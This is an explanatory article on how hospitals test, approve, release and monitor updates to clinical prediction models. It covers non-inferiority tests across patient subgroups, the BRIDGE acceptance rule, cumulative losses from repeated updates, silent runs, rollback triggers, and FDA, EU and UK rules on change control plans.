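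The bounds for 100 patients are approximate because they depend on only 14 flips. If new errors and corrections were equally likely, at least 10 of the 14 flips would be new errors about 9% of the time. An exact calculation like this is safer for small subgroups.

The non-inferiority test can block a harmless update for lack of data. Suppose the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one in this subgroup but flips 14% of classifications. With a two-point tolerance, the hospital would need about 950 patients from the subgroup for a 50% chance of passing, and about 2,200 for an 80% chance. If the new model were really three points better, the hospital would need only about 340 for an 80% chance. The test therefore needs much less data to approve a large improvement than an update that does no harm. It also needs less data when the update flips fewer patients.

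### Thirty-two subgroups or a hundred candidates

Zhang and colleagues simulated both rules with a model that gained eight points in most subgroups but lost 2.2 points in one, where the tolerance was a loss of two points. Each subgroup had 512 observations. The table shows how often each rule, and a third that uses only the observed loss, approved this model in 20,000 trials. When there was only one subgroup, the model's only change was the loss.

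| Rule | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless the data prove harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Approve if every observed loss is within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Approve only if every subgroup passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The proven-harm rule becomes less likely to detect harm as the number of subgroups grows, because it includes the usual correction for multiple tests. With 32 subgroups, it requires much stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction, because a harmful model has to pass in the subgroup it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5% regardless of the number of subgroups.

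The simulated loss was barely over the limit, so the 99.7% figure does not apply to severe harm. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an example with a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of five and a standard error of ten. The proven-harm rule would approve that model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test would approve it less than 0.1% of the time.

Each subgroup added to the test makes it harder for a safe model to pass. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing in each of 32 subgroups, and the results are independent, it passes in all of them only 3% of the time. A hospital should therefore choose a short list of subgroups where harm is plausible or would matter most.

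Testing many candidates on the same patients makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 slightly harmful models and approved any that passed a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Developers can also choose one candidate on separate data and test only that one. For example, a developer with 150 retrained models should pick the most compatible one before the final test.

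Their experiments on real data used small neural networks that read handwritten digits, not clinical data. No update passed the strict test, even when further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. Failure was almost inevitable because each digit had only 35 to 37 test images and the test used a very cautious bound that makes no assumption about how often the two models disagree. With 36 images, this bound lies about 41 percentage points below the observed difference, so with a three-point tolerance the new network would have had to gain about 38 points on every digit to pass. An update with no observed change would need about 6,700 images per digit to pass. Under the paired formula above, about 150 would give it an even chance if 5% of classifications flipped, although that formula is only approximate in small samples. The experiments show that the old model stays in place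 when there is too little evidence, but they don't show how often a hospital with adequate data could approve a good update.

### BRIDGE, an acceptance rule for limited data

A hospital may have too few patients to set some aside for choosing a model and others for judging it. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a way to use the same patients for both:

1. Divide the patients into three equal parts.
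2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and compare it with the old model on the third.
3. Repeat this until each part has served once for judging, and combine the three sets of results.
4. Resample the combined results 20,000 times. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds a set margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

For net benefit, the margin is five extra net true positives per 1,000 patients. If the update passes, the developer chooses the candidate again using all three parts, so the deployed model can differ slightly from those tested with BRIDGE.

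Sunaryono compared the rule with a simple one that accepts any measured gain, using 12 clinical tasks that included predicting death in intensive care and identifying survey respondents with diabetes. Sunaryono repeated each task 200 times with different random divisions of the data. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did not raise net benefit at a 20% threshold in a separate set of patients.

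| | Accept any measured gain | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Updates accepted | 2,266 | 1,199 |
| False improvements accepted | 453 (20.0%) | 0 |
| Real improvements accepted | 1,813 | 1,199 |

BRIDGE therefore rejected 614 of the real improvements that the simple rule accepted, about a third of the total. Roughly 300 of these exceeded the margin. Setting aside a third of the patients for testing updates also let through no false improvements, but it accepted only 987 updates, so reusing the data helped.

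The evidence for the fall from 20.0% to zero is weaker than the number of decisions suggests. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the false improvements came from two US health surveys. When Sunaryono treated the sources as the unit of analysis, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt. An earlier one, which used a different performance measure, had failed its preset criterion.

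The old models were also easy to improve on, because they flagged patients at a predicted risk of 50% while the study measured net benefit at 20%. Many updates could increase net benefit simply by lowering the threshold. On average, the updates that BRIDGE accepted raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 true positives and 197 false alarms. That is a gain if one true positive is worth four false alarms, but few wards could handle four times as many alerts. BRIDGE checks only one overall measure, so the hospital still has to check alert volume, new errors and subgroups itself.

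Separating the choice of a candidate from the judgment of it was not the main reason for the result. On the clinical tasks, this separation alone reduced the share of false improvements to 7.7%, while requiring 95% of the resampled gains to be above zero reduced it to 2.7%. Adding the margin to that requirement reduced the share to zero, even without the separation. The separation mattered more when there were many candidates. On 11 other datasets with 11,249 candidate settings, it reduced the share of accepted updates that were false improvements from 9.2% to 3.4%.

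A hospital can use one of Sunaryono's findings without adopting the whole procedure. Across the study's five datasets, between 38% and 64% of updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with between 0% and 4% of updates with a gain above two points. A tiny gain on the data used to select the model is therefore very little evidence that the new model is better.

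### How small losses add up

A tolerance allows a small loss at each update, and these losses can add up. With a two-point tolerance, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and still pass, leaving the hospital with a model 7.5 points worse than the original. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep, in which a series of trials leads to the approval of drugs that are each slightly worse than the last.

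In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a developer who keeps proposing new models. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them improved. In one scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another scenario, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end. Specificity was almost identical.

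| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved model | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing a new model only with the latest approved one allowed the decline in the first scenario. Comparing it only with the first model failed in the second scenario, because once performance had risen well above the original level, the first model was an easy standard to meet. Only comparing it with every approved model worked in both scenarios. This requires a hospital to keep its earlier models in working order so that it can run them on current patients.

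Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If a developer proposes 20 unacceptable models and each has a 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 64%. Feng and colleagues' strictest policy therefore limits the total error allowed in a period and divides it among the tests in that period, which makes each test harder to pass. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.75 with this policy, 0.77 when comparing only with the latest model and 0.79 when approving everything. Sensitivity ended at about 0.80 under all three policies, so stricter testing delayed the improvement but did not reduce it.

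These protections work less well when patients or care change. In a simulation where the better of two models depended on the date, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. Feng (2020) adds in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* that existing methods for limiting errors across a series of tests assume that the data do not change. Drift can also make the test too easy, since a new model may match an old one only because the old one has deteriorated. An absolute standard, such as good calibration or a higher net benefit than flagging every patient, guards against this.

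Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years and leave routine updates to an approval policy in between. A hospital could combine these reviews with a cumulative limit on losses, which Zhang and colleagues mention. For example, it might allow a total loss of two points between reviews, however many updates it makes.

### Blocking bad updates and delaying good ones

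A stricter test blocks more of the harmful updates but also delays more of the useful ones. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that someone forced to choose should take the option with the highest expected benefit. On this view, a hospital that must pick a model today should pick the one that looks better, even if the evidence is limited.

Sunaryono's clinical results partly support this. The simple rule's total gain, calculated as the number of accepted updates times their average gain, was about 6% larger than BRIDGE's. The updates that only the simple rule accepted were slightly beneficial on average, even though they included all 453 false improvements. A hospital would do better to accept them if changing models caused no disruption. But BRIDGE achieved nearly the same gain with roughly half as many changes, and each change can introduce new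 errors and require relearning and work on alert settings. Most hospitals therefore have good reason to skip small, uncertain gains.

The subgroup example is harder to settle. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, 100 of them in the subgroup, collecting data on 950 subgroup patients would take more than nine months. If the observed rates are accurate, waiting that long would result in nearly 300 fewer correct classifications overall, but about 57 fewer wrong ones in the subgroup. A hospital that counts every patient's errors equally would update now. A hospital might wait if it judges that the subgroup's errors are more serious, or that gains for other patients do not justify making the model worse for this group. Clinicians and patients should help make this judgment because it cannot be made from the statistics alone.

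The hospital may be able to shorten the wait by pooling data with other hospitals that use both models, or by running the new model silently while more outcomes arrive. It can also ask the developer for a candidate that reclassifies fewer patients in the subgroup. If the old model is failing, a wider tolerance is reasonable because keeping that model is also harmful, but the hospital still has to set the tolerance before the test.

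## Putting an approved update into use

A model that has passed tests on data from past patients can still fail at release if the live data, alert settings or staff are not ready for it. Saelmans and colleagues recommend a written plan for when and how to update each model, but few of the models they reviewed had been updated. Most advice on release is therefore based on reasoning, with little measured evidence.

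Two hospital groups accounted for a quarter of the models in that review. Both had set up teams of clinicians, data scientists and hospital software experts who met frequently. Releasing an update requires the same mix of people, because no one specialty covers the model, the ward routines and the record system.

### Running the new model silently

In a silent run, the new model scores current patients as their data arrive, but staff see only the old model's scores. This can expose faults that a test on past records misses. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 08:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:00. If the archive stores the result under 08:00, then in a test on past records the model will use it to calculate a 09:00 score, even though a live model would not have had the result until 10:00.

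An analyst can check for faults in the live data feed by saving the inputs the model receives, scoring the same patients later from the archive, and comparing the two sets of scores. Because the model is the same, any difference probably comes from the data feed.

The silent run also forecasts the workload. For instance, before any nurse received an alert, the silent test of the Epic sepsis model at Mass General Brigham showed how many hospital visits a threshold would flag.

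A week or two is often enough to estimate alert volume, but sensitivity, the share of cases caught, takes longer to estimate because the hospital has to wait for outcomes. Suppose a model runs for four weeks on 2,000 patients, flags 200 of them, and catches 60 of the 100 who have the outcome. The 95% interval is about 8.7% to 11.3% for its alert rate and about 50% to 70% for its sensitivity.

### Resetting the threshold

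After the update, the hospital can keep the same risk cut-off, the same number of alerts or the same sensitivity, but rarely more than one. In the invented example below, the last column shows the net benefit for a hospital that accepts four false alarms for each case caught, calculated as the number of cases caught minus a quarter of the number of false alarms.

| Model and choice | Threshold | Patients flagged | Cases caught | False alarms | Net cases caught |
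|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 25.0 |
| New, same risk cut-off | 20% | 120 | 52 | 68 | 35.0 |
| New, same sensitivity | 17% | 163 | 60 | 103 | 34.3 |
| New, same alert volume | 14% | 200 | 66 | 134 | 32.5 |

As with recalibration, the choice depends on why the hospital set the old threshold. If the threshold was based on benefits and harms, keeping the cut-off is suitable, provided the new model is well calibrated. This option has the highest net benefit here, but it misses eight more cases than the old model did, and staff should be told this before the release. If the threshold was based on the number of nurses, keeping the alert volume is suitable, and here it catches six more cases with the same number of alerts. Keeping the sensitivity suits a hospital that is satisfied with the share of cases it catches and wants fewer alerts.

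None of these choices keeps the same patients on the list. In the first and last rows, both models flag 200 patients, but only 150 of those could be the same people. The hospital therefore needs to count new errors at the threshold it will use. If it changes the threshold from the approval test because of the silent run, it has to recalculate the test results, including those for subgroups. An update that adds data available for only some patients may need separate thresholds, as in the emergency department study.

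A vendor's default threshold is only a starting point, as the widely differing thresholds for the Epic model at four health systems showed.

### Finding everything that reads the score

Of the 56 models that Saelmans and colleagues reviewed, 35 ran inside the hospital's information system, where alert rules, screens and other models can read the score automatically. An analyst can search that system for every use of the score. Another 18 were web applications, whose results staff may copy into notes or paper protocols. The only way to find those uses is to ask the staff.

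Each use of the score needs an owner who confirms that it still works. The most direct test is to feed the silent scores into a copy of each rule and count how often it triggers. For example, a rule might page a doctor whenever a patient's score rises by ten points in an hour. If the new model scores patients higher on average, switching models could set off pages for stable patients. To prevent this, the hospital can calculate new-model scores for the previous few hours and have the rule compare only scores from the same version.

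No hospital has published an account of such an audit, so this advice rests on reasoning alone. The work is tedious, but an overlooked rule can keep using the wrong scale for months.

### Update cards and their critics

Hatherley suggests that developers issue an "update card" with each release. The card would describe changes in the model's performance, limitations and biases, and in the mix of patients in its training data. It could also describe a shift in what he calls the system's "point-of-view", such as a tendency to diagnose a condition more readily than before.

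He doubts that the cards would help much. He has already objected that general summaries explain little about individual patients and add to mental load, and he also points out that a developer can't keep the cards up to date if a model changes every other day.

The objection that updates are too frequent to announce individually is strong for models that learn continuously but weak for most hospital models, which rarely change. A hospital that can't write a useful notice for each update should probably update less often.

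Although a card cannot explain an individual prediction, as Hatherley rightly says, it can describe changes that affect groups of patients. Much of what users learn about a model concerns such groups, as when the doctor came to trust its predictions for the elderly. That doctor would know which habit to change after reading that "the new version misses more infections in patients over 75." The evaluator can find the affected groups by looking at where the new errors are concentrated.

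Longer update cards take users more effort to read. Ward staff need a few lines on which patients are affected, how the number of alerts will change and what to do differently, with the full card available to those who want it. Showing one or two example patients scored by both versions may also help, as side-by-side viewing did in the grid-game experiment. Nobody has tested whether update cards improve clinicians' decisions.

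Hatherley also considers software that would address the doctor's question directly by explaining why the current version gave a patient a different diagnosis from the one an earlier version gave a similar patient. For complex models, however, these explanations would only approximate the real reasons, and a plausible but wrong explanation could make the doctor overconfident.

The timing of a notice should also depend on how much the update affects operations. National regulators coordinate their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes a simple release note for changes with little effect on operations and an advance warning for major ones. Any update that moves a threshold or changes the number of alerts calls for an advance warning.

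### Version labels and a way back

Every score should be stored with the version of the model that produced it and the threshold then in use. These labels keep doctors from mistaking a change in the formula for a change in the patient, and analysts from mixing two scales in one training set. Charts should show a visible break where the model changed. IMDRF advises that information for users match the version they have and leave out planned changes that the manufacturer has not yet made.

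The hospital should also be able to restore the old model quickly. This requires keeping the old thresholds, alert rules and data feeds as well as the model file, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. The simplest way to be sure that the old model still works is to keep running it silently for the first few months.

This also lets the comparison continue, but it becomes less fair to the new model once staff act on that model's alerts, because each death they prevent then looks like a false alarm.

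Restoring the old model is itself an update. Staff who have begun to adjust to the new model have to readjust, so they need a notice about the change back too.

### Monitoring and the decision to go back

The hospital should decide before the release what would make it restore the old model. Afterwards, people who worked on the update may be reluctant to abandon it, and others may overreact to a single memorable miss. The table lists possible triggers for the example hospital if it chose to keep the alert volume the same. The numbers are illustrative because no published study establishes which triggers work best.

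| Signal | Earliest useful reading | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a score | One hour | More than 2% | Restore the old model if it is still scoring them |
| Alerts per week | One week | Fewer than 29 or more than 71 | Find the cause, and restore the old model if the update is responsible |
| Share of cases caught | Four weeks, plus the wait for outcomes | Below 50% | Compare with the old model on the same patients |
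| Serious harm linked to a new error | Any time | One case confirmed by clinicians | Stop relying on the new model for similar patients until reviewed |

The alert limits come from the silent run, which produced 200 alerts in four weeks, or 50 a week. The limits are three standard deviations either side of 50, with the standard deviation taken as √50, or about 7, which assumes that alerts arrive independently. Real counts vary more, for instance during a flu outbreak, so a hospital with a longer silent run should use the variation it observed.

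A rise in missed cases takes longer to detect. The new model caught 66% of cases in the silent run. With 25 cases in a week, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, so a fall to 50% could easily be due to chance. With 100 cases, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same fall would be hard to dismiss as chance.

When a rollback trigger is met, staff should compare the old and new models before returning to the old one, unless the new model has plainly stopped working. If a laboratory feed fails, for example, both models may perform worse, and returning to the old one would not help.

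Bilionis and colleagues propose monitoring each version on two sets of patients. The next period's patients show how the model performs in current use, but they may be harder to predict than earlier ones. A fixed set of past patients, kept out of every retraining, removes this difference, so any change in the results comes from the model. Bilionis and colleagues also compare each version across demographic groups on the share of patients flagged, the share of cases caught and AUROC.

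### The US predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law enacted in December 2022 created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA has already authorized.

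The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in final form in August 2025. Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
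- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A plan for a sepsis model might, for example, allow yearly retraining on recent patients if sensitivity stays above a stated level. Plans can cover automatic or manual updates, at every site or only one, but the changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). A change outside the plan needs a new submission, as do most changes to the plan itself.

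The 2022 law also lets the FDA require performance standards for changes made under a plan, and notification if the device does not function as intended. The FDA added a section on version control when it finalized an earlier version of the guidance in December 2024 (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*).

The FDA's summary of the current guidance does not mention comparing the old and new models on individual patients. IMDRF suggests comparing each changed version of the software with the unchanged one, and it expects the changed version to keep meeting the earlier performance requirements. But a manufacturer could meet both conditions with overall results alone. In the 1,000-patient example, even the update that made 120 new errors might pass, because it raised overall accuracy. A manufacturer can add a limit on new errors to its acceptance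 criteria, and a hospital can ask for one when it buys the model.

The December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* includes a safeguard against small losses in performance that add up. Some manufacturers gain clearance by showing that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version FDA authorized before those changes. This prevents a gradually worsening device from lowering the standard for later ones, but it doesn't limit how much a single device can worsen under its own plan. To address that, IMDRF recommends monitoring the cumulative effect of changes.

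Other parts of the US framework are unfinished. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifecycle in January 2025. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### How many approved devices report updates

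Public records contain few examples of retraining. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu and colleagues (2024) found reports of retraining on new data for less than 2% of AI devices authorized by the FDA, and reports of new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. In April 2026, Bilionis and colleagues wrote that there were still few reports of retraining after release.

The true number of updates may be higher. When a change needs no submission, the manufacturer records it in its own files, where hospitals can't see it. Authorized plans could hide more updates, because they remove the submission that would otherwise have created a public record. A hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to notify it of every change to the model.

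### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a change that could affect a certified device's safety or performance generally needs approval from the notified body, the independent organisation that certified it. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, medical AI classed as high-risk also needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and was not foreseen in the original assessment.

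Changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. This rule resembles the US plan. Neither EU law requires counting the patients whom only the new version misclassifies.

As enacted, the AI Act's high-risk rules were to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, so anyone planning a release should check which date applies.

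In 2023, the UK regulator, the MHRA, and its US and Canadian counterparts jointly published non-binding guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept such plans, so a vendor that sells in several countries may have to release the same update at different times. Hospitals that compare or pool scores across borders then need the version label even more.

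### Models outside the device rules

Some risk models fall outside these requirements. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has relaxed oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. A short published formula fits that description more easily than a model built from many decision trees, but whether a model is exempt depends on the details of the product.

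The regulatory status of models that US hospitals build for their own patients is contested. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

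The EU's Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes for its own use from most requirements, including certification by a notified body. The institution must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, document the device and justify its claim that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It also can't transfer the device to another legal entity, so a hospital that shares its updated model with another trust or a company may lose the exemption.

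If no regulator reviews an update, the hospital has to review it instead. It can use the three parts of a US plan as a template, add a limit on new errors, and give someone outside the development team the authority to stop the release.
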